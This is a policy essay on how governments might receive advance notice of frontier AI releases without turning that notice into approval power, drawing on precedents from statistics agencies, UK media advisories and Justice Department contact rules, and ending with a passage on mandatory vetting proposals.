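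In the hospital example, the developer could discover on day 0 that its model breaks into the dispensing program and report it on day 25, five days before launch. The hospitals would lose 25 of the 40 days they needed for repairs, and the damage would be easy to miss because officials would still receive a notice before the release.

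## Arrangements in which officials are told in advance but do not decide

Outside AI, officials often learn in advance about decisions they do not make. For example, American statisticians give the President the employment figures the day before publishing them, and British editors ask a government-paid adviser about stories that touch on national security. Most of these arrangements have lasted for decades, but all have failed at times, usually because somebody leaked the information or pressured the person making the decision.

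| Arrangement | Who learns in advance, and when | What they may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economic statistics | The President, usually the afternoon before | Prepare a response, but not comment until 30 minutes after release | The statistical agency |
| UK national statistics, until July 2017 | Named ministers and officials, up to 24 hours before | Prepare a response | The statistics office |
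| New Zealand's "no surprises" convention | The responsible minister, often just before the matter becomes public | Take note, if the law requires officials to decide independently | The department's officials |
| UK media advisory notices | An adviser, whenever an editor chooses to ask | Advise and negotiate | The editor |
| US Justice Department contacts policy | The President and White House lawyers, when the President's duties require it | Speak to the department's most senior officials | Prosecutors and their superiors |

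### American statistics: the afternoon before publication

The US government classifies 36 statistics as principal economic indicators, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*. They include the monthly employment figures, which can move markets within seconds and lose a president votes.

In 1971 the Nixon administration ended the monthly press briefings at which government statisticians explained the unemployment figures, after the statisticians had described the figures less favourably than the Labor Secretary did. Congress responded with monthly hearings on unemployment, and the White House budget office issued Statistical Policy Directive No. 3 on how agencies should release economic indicators (Office of Management and Budget, 2008).

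The current rules are in the Office of Management and Budget's *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024). Each agency publishes its release dates for the coming year. It may change a date only in special, unforeseen circumstances, and must explain why. It sends the figures to the President, through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, as soon as they are available, typically the afternoon before release. The agency may show them to others under embargo, but no more than 30 minutes before release.

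The directive also restricts when informed officials may speak. Nobody in the executive branch except the agency's own technical experts may comment publicly until 30 minutes after the release, so that the public sees the figures before it hears the administration's interpretation. The budget office shortened the wait from an hour in 2024 because markets and the press now react so quickly, although none of the 12 public comments it received supported the change. COPAFS, a council of statisticians' associations, had argued in its *Comments on Federal Register Notice FR Doc. 2019-07172 Filed 4-10-19* that the full hour mattered more than ever because politicians can now speak to the public directly on social media.

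The directive gives the President no power to hold back a figure, and the agency does not wait for a reply. The White House budget office can grant an exception to the release schedule, but the agency has to ask for it and show that it is necessary. In the ten years before the 2024 revision, the agencies made more than 3,700 releases. The budget office knew of only five that were unexpectedly late by 30 minutes or more, the longest by two hours, so a politically motivated delay would have stood out.

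The rule on comments failed on 1 June 2018. President Trump had heard the employment figures the evening before. About an hour before their release, he wrote on Twitter that he was looking forward to seeing them at 8:30. He gave no number, but traders took the message as a hint of good news, and the dollar and government bond yields rose. The figures were strong. The directive lists no penalty for an early comment, and it is doubtful that a rule for "employees of the Executive Branch" binds the President. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still published the same figures at the planned time, so the leak gave the President no control over the release.

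On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. Hours later, Trump ordered the dismissal of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He claimed, without giving evidence, that the figures were "rigged".

That morning the bureau had released unwelcome figures on schedule, as the directive requires. But the directive does not protect the commissioner's job, and the law sets her term at four years "unless sooner removed". William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, pointed out that the commissioner does not compile the figures and sees them only once they are final. A president may have good reason to replace the head of an agency whose estimates need large revisions, but dismissing her was an odd way to correct the figures. It did warn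 her successors that they might lose the job over unwelcome figures, and that threat gives a president some influence over the statistics even if he never asks for a change.

### British statistics: from 24 hours' notice to none

In Britain, a 2008 order allowed producers of official statistics to show them to selected ministers and officials before publication. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) published a list of who had this access and for how long. Business ministers, for example, had 24 hours. They could use the time to prepare a response, but had no say over the figures or when the ONS published them.

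The system suffered from leaks. PoliticsHome's *Ministers' early access to official statistics comes to an end* reports that the list of recipients shrank in early 2017, after people leaked figures or passed them on too soon. Research Professional News' *ONS to stop giving ministers preferential access to official data* (2017) adds that a string of suspicious market movements had preceded releases. The economist Alexander Kurov analysed trading for the Wall Street Journal and found that the pound tended to move in the right direction before British figures came out, as though some traders already knew them.

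Such movements could come from leaks or from skilled forecasting. Kurov and colleagues later found that the early movements disappeared after the ONS ended advance access. Leaks are the likelier explanation, because ending access would not have made traders worse at forecasting.

Public Finance's *ONS scraps pre-release access for ministers* (2017) reports that stricter controls on advance access, introduced in March 2017, lasted about three months before John Pullinger, the National Statistician, concluded that they were not working. Pullinger's *Letter from John Pullinger to Sir David Norgrove 15 June 2017* (2017) also mentions a letter to The Times from 114 academics and other experts. He decided that advance access did more harm than good to public trust, and ended it for ONS statistics from 1 July. Norgrove (2017), chair of the UK Statistics Authority, replied in *Letter from Sir David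 Norgrove to John Pullinger 15 June 2017* that the authority did not believe ministers should see statistics before Parliament and the public.

Pullinger could end the access because the order set a maximum period for it but gave ministers no right to it. He allowed exceptions, and the Office for National Statistics publishes the details of each one it grants.

Other parts of government kept early access. The Department for Education's *Pre-release access list* (2017), published three days after the ONS change, shows ministers and their special advisers still receiving school statistics up to 24 hours early. HM Treasury (2017) explained that some of its staff also continued to see data on the public finances in advance because they use it to manage those finances.

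### New Zealand: telling ministers "for information only"

Under New Zealand's "no surprises" convention, department heads promptly tell ministers about significant matters in their portfolios, especially controversial ones. *Chief Executives and the 'No Surprises' Principle* (2016), guidance from the government's legal office, Crown Law, explains how department heads can inform ministers without seeking their approval.

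Ministers may direct much of a department's work, so a warning about ordinary business can properly lead to an instruction. But officials must make some decisions independently, including decisions about prosecutions, individual employees and the tax affairs of individual people. Before they brief a minister on such a matter, the guidance asks them to consider four things:

- **Purpose:** the briefing is normally for the minister's information only. If the minister's views are relevant to the decision, the official must explain why they are raising the matter.
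- **Timing:** the briefing should come at a point when it will neither compromise the official's independence nor appear to.
- **Manner:** the official should brief in writing, or at least keep a written record, partly to avoid later arguments about what was said.
- **Scope:** the official should tell the minister only as much as the purpose requires.

The timing of a briefing matters most in criminal cases. Officials should generally wait to brief a minister until they have filed charges in court, when it is too late for a minister who dislikes the prosecution to stop it quietly. If the investigation concerns a member of the minister's family or a close associate, officials may have to tell the minister nothing.

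The guidance on requests for official documents distinguishes informing a minister from consulting one. A department that consults its minister about a request has to leave time for an answer, although the department still makes the decision in most cases. A department that only wants to warn the minister about a sensitive release does so when it sends the documents to the requester, or just before, so the warning cannot delay the release.

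If the department instead gave a week's warning, the minister's office could ask it to "take another look" at a few pages. The head of the department, who answers to the minister for most other work, might find that hard to refuse. Critics of the convention fear this kind of interference. The guidance says that a briefing can compromise an official's independence, or appear to, but that informing a minister is not in itself a sign of dependence.

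The best-known failure was a breach of privacy. Officials had used the convention to tell ministers that the state had overpaid the pension of Winston Peters, who led a rival party. The story reached the press during the 2017 election campaign. Peters sued, but the High Court dismissed his claim in 2020 because he could not show who had leaked the story. Edwards (2019), in *Public service policy*, cited the case as a sign that the convention was "seriously compromised". The department had already settled the overpayment with Peters, so the briefing gave ministers no chance to influence its decision, but it gave more people access to information that could damage a political opponent.

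### British editors and the security adviser

The systems for statistics and ministers involve public bodies, but the Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) notices apply to private publishers. Five standing notices describe the kinds of information that could endanger lives, military operations or critical infrastructure if published. An editor with a sensitive story can take it to the DSMA Secretary, who consults the government department concerned. The Secretary might then suggest leaving out a name or blurring a face.

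The editor may accept all, part or none of this advice. The DSMA Committee's *How the system works* explains that the notices have no legal standing and that the Secretary has no authority to give rulings and may advise only on national security. Editors do not have to ask for advice, and because there is no fixed notice period, those who do can ask the day before publication. The DSMA Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that political or official embarrassment is not a valid reason for advising against publication.

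The Secretary works for a committee with seventeen media members and four from government departments, plus a chair from the Ministry of Defence. The government cannot issue a notice without the media members' consent, and their leader helps choose the Secretary. The Ministry of Defence pays the costs, about £250,000 a year. After a review in 2015, the government rejected a proposal for an independent chair, partly because it feared the committee might become an arbitrator rather than an adviser.

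Secrecy law gives the advice more weight than this description suggests. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a journalist who publishes certain leaked information, knowing or having good reason to believe that publication would be damaging, can be imprisoned for up to two years. The DSMA Committee's *What happens if information provided by the media to the Secretary suggests* warns that taking the Secretary's advice does not free editors from their duties under the Act. A government department can also call the police or ask a court for an injunction, though the Secretary takes no part in this.

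An editor who ignores the advice therefore takes a legal risk. If the Secretary has warned that a detail could get an agent killed, an editor who prints it will find it harder to claim ignorance. But Parliament has defined the offence, and the government has to persuade a judge before it can stop a story. The committee describes legal action as slow, expensive and uncertain, so the government has a reason to negotiate.

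Officials can also put pressure on an editor directly. In 2013, after the Guardian had published secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, British officials threatened it with legal action. The government had not obtained an injunction, but staff destroyed computers that held the documents while technicians from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, watched. The newspaper kept copies abroad and continued to publish the stories from New York.

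The system's worst crisis came in 1967, when the Daily Express reported that the security services were collecting copies of private telegrams. Prime Minister Harold Wilson accused the newspaper of breaking the notices. An inquiry found that it had not, but Wilson's government rejected the finding. According to Powerbase's wiki page *Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) Notice System*, the affair almost ended the system. In 1971 the committee replaced all its notices with standing ones, which gave editors a better idea in advance of which subjects might be sensitive.

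The notices have no influence over foreign websites, some small British publishers ignore them, and the largest technology companies mostly stay out of the system. The committee concedes that the system "has never been wholly effective". Mainstream editors, who have the biggest audiences in Britain, generally take part, although they are not required to.

### Presidents and pending decisions

American law has had to settle how far a president may influence a decision that Congress has given to someone else. *Jawboning Administrative Agencies* (Verkuil, 1980) describes how, by 1980, White House economists who wanted to cut the cost of regulation were in open conflict with the agencies that wrote the rules.

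The leading case concerned limits on pollution from new coal-fired power stations. The EPA stopped taking public comments on 15 January 1979, but in the following months it received almost 300 late submissions and met coal companies, senators and the White House. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, claimed that the EPA had been leaning towards a sulphur dioxide limit of 0.55 pounds per million British thermal units of heat, and had retreated to 1.2 under pressure. The group objected to nine meetings, including a briefing for the President and his staff on 30 April that the EPA never recorded in its docket, the public file on the rule.

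In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's limit. The court reasoned that a president must be able to supervise policy within the executive branch, and that officials need to hear arguments from outside their own agency. The Clean Air Act still required the EPA to base its rule only on information in the docket. Because the agency had not relied on anything from the unrecorded meeting, it did not have to disclose the meeting.

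The court admitted that "undisclosed Presidential prodding" might lead an agency to choose a different rule that the docket also supports, and that no judge would be able to tell. A public record therefore limits the reasons an agency can give for a decision, but it cannot rule out political pressure. The GAO, Congress's auditor, later recommended that the EPA record anything outsiders had told the White House about EPA rules, so that companies could not use the White House as a private channel to the agency.

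The judges treated decisions about particular people or companies differently. They wrote that a president has no inherent power to control individuals' rights in such cases, and that fairness may require officials to record any conversation about the outcome. Pressure from Congress would invalidate a decision, they said, only if it was designed to make the official consider something irrelevant under the law and it affected the result. In an earlier case, a congressman had threatened to hold back money for Washington's subway unless the Transportation Secretary approved a bridge. Senator Robert Byrd, by contrast, had only told the EPA forcefully what he thought of its coal rule.

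The Justice Department has had a policy on White House contacts since 1979. Attorney General Merrick Garland set out a strict version in a 2021 memorandum to staff. The department would tell the White House about a current or planned case only if the President needed the information for his duties and sharing it was appropriate from a law enforcement perspective. Only the attorney general or the deputy could start such a conversation, and only with the President, the Vice President or the White House's top lawyers. One other senior official could take part in conversations about civil cases. An employee who received a call from anyone else had to redirect it and report it.

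The White House (2021) adopted a matching policy, under which its Counsel's Office made most first contacts with the department. The rules were looser for national security, where Garland wanted "frequent and expeditious communications". White House national security staff could speak to the department directly, as long as senior lawyers on both sides knew about it. This exception did not cover pending court cases.

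These policies are not laws, and each administration can interpret or replace them. At her confirmation hearing for attorney general in January 2025, Pam Bondi promised to "follow the contacts policy" (Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, 2025). In February the White House issued its own memo emphasising the President's freedom to discuss matters with her. In October the nominee to head the Justice Department's criminal division told the Senate that the department's policy no longer applied, then wrote two days later that it did. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Criminal Chief Pick Misspoke to Senate on White House Policy* concluded that the White House and the department might have inconsistent rules.

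By then a president had shown how little the policy could restrain him. In September 2025 Trump publicly urged Attorney General Bondi to prosecute several of his opponents. The policy limits who may speak to whom, so it allows the President to contact the attorney general and ask for almost anything. The administration also forced out the chief federal prosecutor in eastern Virginia. Bloomberg Government's *How Trump's Justice Department Departed from Tradition in 2025* reports that the administration's replacement was willing to charge Trump's political enemies. She obtained charges against James Comey, a former FBI director, within days, but a judge dismissed the case in November because her appointment was unlawful.

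### Where the separation held

Officials have interfered least when they learned of a decision too late to change it. The President receives employment figures after they are final, and the agency has announced the publication time long before. A New Zealand minister usually hears about a prosecution once the charges are in court. In both cases, an official who wanted a different outcome would have to reverse something already complete or about to become public.

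It also helps if the official knows that nobody expects an answer. New Zealand's written briefings state that they are for information only, and the American statistical agencies publish whether or not the President responds. The media notices do invite a reply, but it comes from an adviser who serves both sides and cannot issue rulings. The Justice Department's policy similarly has a few senior people handle contacts, so that junior prosecutors do not have to turn down the White House themselves.

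The Commissioner of Labor Statistics and the prosecutor in Virginia worked under detailed rules, but a president could dismiss them, and both lost their jobs. British editors have much weaker formal protections, but the government does not employ them, and they have gone on rejecting its advice for decades. An independent position seems to protect a decision-maker better than detailed rules do, although these few cases cannot prove it. Successful pressure may never become public, so the arrangements may have worked less well than they appear to.

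### Why AI developers are in a different position

The President cannot dismiss the head of a private company, so a developer's chief executive has some of the independence of a newspaper editor. But officials have more ways to punish a developer than to punish a newspaper, which usually does not need an export licence or a defence contract to publish.

The advance notice for statistics is also much shorter than AI would require. An afternoon gives the President's advisers time to write a statement but little time to bargain. The software maker in the hospital example needs 40 days for repairs, so officials would have 40 days to ask for changes. Telling officials only when the decision is final works well for prosecutions and statistics, but here it would defeat the purpose of the notice.

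Statistical releases are also routine. Thousands of them follow a published calendar, so even a two-hour delay stands out. A developer launches a frontier model a few times a year, often without announcing a date, and may postpone a launch because of a bug or a shortage of computing power. Outsiders who notice a delay therefore cannot tell whether an official asked for it.

Officials also have better reasons to interfere with a model's release than with a statistic's. Delaying bad employment figures mainly protects the government, so the public can safely assume that is the motive. But when a government asks a developer to delay a release, it may be protecting hospitals or punishing a critic, and the request can look the same either way.

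The media notices are the closest parallel to the situation of AI developers, because they involve private companies, irregular timing and real dangers to security. But an editor can often remove one name and publish the rest the same day, whereas a developer cannot easily remove a model's ability to break into the dispensing program without damaging its other programming skills. The developer may have to choose between adding a safeguard that users can get around and holding back the whole model, so following the advice could mean giving up far more than a newspaper does.

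## Rules that keep a notice channel from becoming an approval channel

Defenders need weeks of warning, so written rules have to stop officials from using that time to take over the release decision. Most of these rules can come from the arrangements for statistics, prosecutions and editors, although no government has tried the combination on AI. A president could impose the rules on federal agencies by executive order. Congress would need longer to pass a law, but the next president could not revoke it alone.

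### From notice to release

The developer sends its notice a fixed time before release, for example 45 days, so that officials can't complain that it came too late and ask for extra weeks. A published list sets the contents: the planned date, the release stage, test results, safeguards and known weaknesses. The recipient has three working days to name a missing item, after which the notice counts as complete. The list and this deadline prevent officials from repeatedly finding something missing.

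These rules oblige a developer to choose a launch date and run its main tests about six weeks ahead, while it is still improving the model. It can send updates, but they must not restart the 45 days, or reporting a late discovery would delay the launch. Officials also prefer to test a model close to its final form. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), they encouraged companies at a White House meeting in August to share models as near to release as possible. The developer could supply an early version with the notice and the final one as soon as it exists.

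The notice goes to a named official at one technical office, such as CAISI. If several offices receive it, each can make its own requests, and the developer cannot tell whose opinion matters. The White House's August framework appears to have this fault, since Axios reports that various administration officials, rather than a single office, will take part in a review. However, a single office can become a bottleneck, and it has to turn to other agencies for expertise it lacks.

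Officials may use the notice only for defence and preparation, which means repairing software, warning organisations at risk and protecting government systems. This bars a purchasing office from using the test results to bargain over a contract. The White House framework reportedly guards against theft by limiting which employees can use an unreleased model and keeping detailed logs of who does, but an official with proper access could still use what they learn as leverage. Limiting the purpose this strictly also means that legislators, who could learn a good deal from the notices, would have to rely on published reports.

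The office normally answers with only a receipt. If it usually sent an opinion, developers would begin to wait for one, as OpenAI waited for a "green light" on GPT-5.6. The disadvantage is that developers who want reassurance will not get it, and after an attack the public may ask why officials held a notice for six weeks without objecting.

The developer may release the model on the planned date, and only the developer can change that date. An unfinished test or an unanswered message does not delay the release, so officials cannot block it by doing nothing. The drawback is that a model will sometimes come out while testers are still investigating a real danger. A developer that postpones a release records whether an official had asked it to, so that later readers of the file can tell whether the delay was a concession or was caused by something else, such as a software bug.

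### What officials may say

Officials may share findings freely with the developer. A finding gives the developer something to check or repair, and a rule that made testers hesitate to report flaws would defeat the purpose of testing.

A request for a delay needs more restraint, and so does a request to limit the customers or add a safeguard.

| What the request must have | What can go wrong without it | Cost |
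|---|---|---|
| Written form | An official hints at a penalty by telephone and later denies it | Urgent requests take longer |
| A named official's signature | The developer cannot tell whether the agency or one person in it wants the delay | Officials may shrink from signing a sensible request |
| Reasons, with the findings behind them | An official cites danger to hide another motive | Testers may have to summarise secret evidence |
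| An end date | A short delay becomes an indefinite one | Repairs may take longer than expected |
| The legal authority relied on, or a statement that there is none | The developer mistakes a request for an order | Lawyers have to check the letter |
| A statement that refusal has no consequence | The developer has to guess what refusing will cost | Officials give up leverage that might have protected hospitals |

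An end date achieves little if officials can renew the request every two weeks. The protocol could allow one renewal and require the official to explain what has changed.

The Justice Department adopted similar language in 2024 for warning social media companies about foreign influence campaigns. According to *The Justice Department's new social media policies look promising for free speech*, by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), officials were to make clear that they were "not asking the company to take any action" and would take no adverse action over its response. FIRE welcomed this but compared such contacts to a boss asking an employee to stay late, which sounds like a request but isn't one. It also wondered how voluntary the arrangement would remain if the department thought a threat serious enough.

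That doubt also applies to AI. A promise that refusal will have no consequences is believable only if someone can detect a breach, so its credibility depends on what records officials keep and who has the power to punish.

### Three illustrative messages

The following invented messages show how the rules work. A developer gives notice on 1 February 2027 that it will release a model on 18 March, 45 days later. The model can break into the hospital dispensing program from the earlier example. The program's maker needs 40 days to repair it and can finish on 13 March. On 18 February, government testers discover that the model can also break into a second dispensing program. That program's maker also needs 40 days and cannot finish before 30 March.

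**Illustration: a permissible reply to a notice**

> We received your notice on 1 February 2027. It contains every item on the published list. This receipt is not an approval, and you do not need one. You may release the model on 18 March whether or not you hear from us again.

**Illustration: a permissible warning, with a request**

> On 18 February our testers used the model to break into a second program that hospitals use to dispense medicine. I attach their record. The maker expects to finish its repairs on 30 March, 12 days after your planned release.
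>
> I ask you to consider releasing the model on 30 March, or making it refuse requests about this program until then. My request ends that day. I rely on no legal authority. You may decline without giving a reason, and the protocol forbids every federal agency to treat you differently if you do. I have entered this letter in the log.
>
> [Name, position and signature]

**Illustration: an improper demand**

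> Several of us are uneasy about 18 March, and we'd expect you to hold off until everyone here is comfortable. I know you have licence applications with the department, and I would hate to see this complicate them. Let's keep it off email, so call me.

The official could have stopped after the first paragraph of the warning, which contains only a finding. The second paragraph adds a request, but the developer can see the reason for it, weigh a 12-day delay against 12 days of risk to hospitals, and refuse.

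The demand is polite, but the developer learns nothing from it about the danger or the length of the delay. The hint about licences is close to what courts treat as coercion. Without that hint, a developer might well lose in court, but the message would still break the protocol because it has no findings, end date or signature. The protocol is stricter than the constitutional test here, and applying it doesn't require anyone to judge how threatening a sentence sounds.

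### A log that the public can eventually read

Officials log every contact with a developer about a release, including telephone calls. Two proposals for social media show how this could work.

FIRE's *Social Media Administrative Reporting Transparency (SMART) Act* (2024) is a model law under which the White House budget office would publish federal officials' communications with platforms about users' content within 72 hours. Each entry would include a copy or description of the message, the reason for it, any working relationship with the platform and the statutory authority for the contact. In *Testimony of Will Creeley*, Creeley (2025) told a Senate committee on FIRE's behalf that the law is needed because usually only the government and the platform know about government pressure on the platform, and neither wants to disclose it.

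Will Duffield of the Cato Institute drafted a rival bill in the Knight Institute's *Toward a Jawboning Transparency Act* (2023). Officials would have to report a request by the end of the next business day, even if they passed it on through a third party, though the bill allows redactions. An official who failed to report could lose his job or pay a penalty of up to $10,000, whereas FIRE's draft sets no penalty. Duffield favors disclosure mainly because Congress would not have to define improper pressure first, since officials would report both acceptable and improper requests.

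Neither text would cover a request to delay a model's release. FIRE's draft concerns content that a platform has published. Duffield's applies to requests based on protected speech or association, so it would leave officials and developers arguing over whether a model is speech. A law for AI could cover any contact about the timing, recipients or safeguards of a release. FIRE's draft also exempts the President and Vice President, but not a cabinet secretary.

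Publishing the letter within 72 hours would be dangerous in the hospital example, because attackers would learn on 21 February that the second program had a flaw, 37 days before the repairs were ready. The budget office could instead publish the letter once the repairs are complete, and no later than perhaps six months after the request. The delay weakens the log, since readers learn of improper pressure only after it has worked. An inspector general could reduce that weakness by reading new entries at once.

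Developers should also be free to publish what officials write to them, apart from details that would help an attacker. Banks generally lack that freedom, which is one reason informal pressure on them can last for years.

FIRE doubts that disclosure is enough. Creeley told the senators that officials must face real deterrence, and FIRE wants Congress to let people sue federal officials for damages when they violate constitutional rights. A log would make such cases easier to prove, but it could also lead people to hold these conversations without keeping a record.

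### Keeping recipients apart from officials who can punish

The people who receive notices should not work on procurement, export controls or enforcement, or discuss the notices with colleagues who do. Otherwise a developer has to assume that every weakness it reports may affect a contract or a licence.

During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Hegseth both negotiated the terms for using Claude and held the power to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Mondaq reports that when he threatened to use that power in February 2026, he raised no concern that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

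Keeping notices separate from export-control decisions is hard in the Commerce Department because CAISI and the export-control bureau both answer to the Commerce Secretary. Separating their staffs does little good if the secretary can read a notice and then sign an export order. The rule would have to keep notices from the secretary too, even though the public will hold him responsible for what they cover. Moving CAISI to another department would avoid this problem, but that department would probably have its own contracts and investigations to keep separate from the notices.

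Separation also slows the government down, since an export official may know something about a foreign buyer that the testers need. In a real emergency, information has to cross the barrier quickly:

1. The head of the receiving office writes down the danger, the evidence and the reason why a warning will not be enough.
2. The office sends this referral to a named official at the agency with the relevant legal power, and a copy to the developer. It does not recommend a penalty.
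3. The developer has 24 hours to answer, or less if people could come to harm sooner.
4. The agency decides under its own law. If it issues an order, it does so in writing and gives reasons.

The definition of an emergency matters more than the steps. A model's general hacking skill should not qualify, because then every frontier model might. An example of an emergency would be testers finding on 16 March that the model could switch off ventilators through a flaw that nobody could repair before the release on 18 March.

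Officials could also abuse this route by mentioning a possible referral whenever a developer hesitates. The protocol should forbid them from mentioning referral when they request a delay, and someone who took no part in the discussions with the developer should confirm each referral. Whether the second agency should have a statutory power to suspend a model is a separate question.

### The dispute over publishing the White House framework

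Outsiders need to be able to read the rules to check whether officials follow them. The White House has shown selected companies its framework for early access but refused to publish it. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) recounts that on 3 August 2026 an official acknowledged the document was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led a 9 September letter asking the President to publish the framework. The 28 signatories ranged from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity. They wanted the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public, but accepted that the government might have good reason to withhold some parts.

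The signatories also complained that the secrecy favours the largest developers, which had seen the text. The secrecy also affects investors. In a declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed with its lawsuit, the investor Tom Chavez wrote that in more than 25 years he had never had to make decisions in a sector whose federal rules outsiders could not read.

The complaint is sound, but the large companies' advantage may come more from their access to officials than from having the text. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that some smaller companies also attended the August meeting. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' sources, and defines neither term clearly. A company that has read it may still not know whether its model is covered,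 but it can ask someone at the White House. A company outside the process may not know whom to ask. The framework excludes open models, and their developers had to learn this from a leak.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal bodies on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. On 30 October, the four bodies refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a blog post that summarises the government's letter and index, counts 60 pages in the withheld records, including seven for the framework itself. Of the 30 records, 28 are messages to AI companies about trusted partners.

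The government argues that disclosure could gravely damage national security. It also cites confidential business information and the privacy of internal advice. Some of these arguments are persuasive. There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret, and thieves could use a list of organisations that hold an unreleased hacking model to choose their targets. The partners' names also come from developers' customer lists, which competitors would like to see.

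These reasons don't justify withholding all seven pages of the framework. The government relied partly on the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information, but its own official had called the document unclassified in August. The government may have classified the text since then, or the official may have been imprecise. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claims as of early November.

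The two sides are closer than the lawsuit suggests, because Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. A compromise could divide the material like this:

| Material | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time limits, named recipients and the default on silence | Publish now | They reveal nothing about the tests |
| Legal authority | Publish now | Developers need to know what they may refuse |
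| Criteria for choosing early users | Publish now | Outsiders can apply and check for favouritism |
| Names of early users | Publish after the early access ends, with exceptions for security | A thief gains less once the model is widely available |
| Test content and the threshold | Keep classified, but tell the developer its result | Publication would help developers and attackers prepare |

Even under this compromise, officials would use a secret threshold to decide which models are covered. A reviewer with a security clearance from outside the agencies that set the threshold could check whether officials apply it consistently.

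### The GPT-5.6 preview under these rules

OpenAI planned to make GPT-5.6 available to everyone on 26 June 2026. With 45 days' notice, the company would have informed CAISI by 12 May, about two weeks before it seems to have begun showing the model to officials. CAISI could have used that time for some of the tests it ran during the preview.

Under the protocol, the two White House offices and Commerce Secretary Lutnick would have sent their concerns to CAISI, and OpenAI would have received one signed letter. The protocol would also have barred Lutnick from discussing the launch with Altman while Lutnick controlled export licences.

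Under these rules, officials could still have asked OpenAI to begin with a small group, but they would have had to give a reason and an end date. They could have suggested hospitals or utilities as early users, but not cleared customers one at a time, which is what Altman objected to. He wrote on X that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. So he might have agreed to a two-week preview anyway, and the public could have read the request by now.

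The records the government is withholding bear on the White House's claim that companies alone make release decisions. Bot Mutiny reports that the index describes the 28 messages as identifying trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The earliest is dated 25 June, the day of Altman's memo about customer-by-customer approval, and the latest 17 September, more than two months after GPT-5.6 became public. The government's own description fits Altman's account better than the White House's, although "cleared" might mean only that officials had checked the partners' security. Publishing the messages would settle whether officials were approving access or only checking security.

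Even if the government had promised in a letter that refusing a request would have no consequences, OpenAI would have known that it had forced Anthropic's best models off the market two weeks earlier. OpenAI might have believed the promise if several developers had already refused requests without being punished, but it would have been among the first to test it.

### The Fable 5 directive under these rules

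The protocol would have changed less in Anthropic's case. The company had already given officials early access to Fable 5. The restriction came three days after release in a legal order, and rules about notices and requests do not cancel an agency's statutory powers.

Under the emergency procedure, CAISI would have tested the technique that Amazon's researchers reported and written a referral, with a copy to Anthropic. The company would have had the evidence in writing and 24 hours to answer, instead of a verbal account and 90 minutes to comply. It might have had time to show officials at least part of its later finding about weaker models before the order took effect. CAISI might also have declined to refer the matter, since its researchers reportedly thought the safeguards were strong.

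David Sacks's claim that the controls came only after Anthropic had refused a request shows a difficulty with promising that refusal will have no consequence. Officials could say they were responding to the danger, which had not gone away, while Anthropic could say they were punishing the refusal. The protocol can require the agency to show that its evidence would have justified the order even if nobody had made a request. A reviewer could then compare the order with the treatment of other models that had similar flaws. Even then, the government's motive may remain uncertain, particularly if the evidence is secret.

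A Commerce Secretary who believed he had the legal power could also have skipped the referral and signed the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. If the protocol existed only as an executive order, Anthropic probably could not have enforced it in court, and the President could have waived it that evening. A statute could let the developer ask a judge to suspend an order that bypassed the procedure. It would be less effective against a phone call from the President, which would be logged only if someone at the White House recorded it or the developer was willing to anger him by reporting it.

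## Whether knowing is enough without a power to stop a release

Suppose the developer that received the warning about the second dispensing program declines to wait and publishes the model's weights on 18 March 2027. Officials have known about the danger for a month, but the repairs will take another 12 days, and until then officials can only urge hospitals to take the program offline. People who want a power to stop releases think this is too little to gain from six weeks of notice.

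The danger also continues after the repairs, because anyone with a copy of the model can use it to look for flaws in other software. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few chips can then run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

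Barnett's argument also counts against relying on a veto over release. He thinks nobody could verify that a developer had deleted every copy of a catastrophically dangerous model, so he would rather stop governments and companies from training one. He adds that nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return lies, so an official with a veto might use it too late. But he does not think existing models are that dangerous, so his argument supports a power to stop models that may come soon more than a power to stop the hacking models of 2026.

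### Third Way's case for mandatory vetting

The centrist think tank Third Way wants a compulsory check before every frontier release. Its paper *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public and should do the same for its most powerful AI models. Developers could release a model only if independent evaluators found it safe. Organisations that defend critical infrastructure would get access first. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit.

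Sexton objects to voluntary testing mainly because a developer can leave whenever it likes. He also thinks CAISI's budget of $15 million is too small for systematic testing, and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. He denies wanting to give the government a standing veto, because he thinks it already has one and uses it unpredictably, based on personal relationships. His proposal would still give someone a veto, but under published rules.

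Medicines are a better comparison than cars for published weights, because a developer cannot take back weights that others have downloaded, just as a patient cannot return a harmful drug already taken. American carmakers certify for themselves that a new car meets federal standards, and the regulator mostly acts later, by testing cars and ordering recalls. That works because owners can bring their cars back to a garage.

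Sexton would accept vetting by either CAISI or private auditors licensed by the government, though he sees drawbacks in both. A government agency may take years to decide, and the White House could interfere with it. Auditors would be paid by the companies they inspect, so they might approve everything, and they would find it harder to get classified information.

### What officials can do with knowledge alone

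Supporters of visibility without a veto reply that an informed government can still help others prepare, enforce existing law and inform new law.

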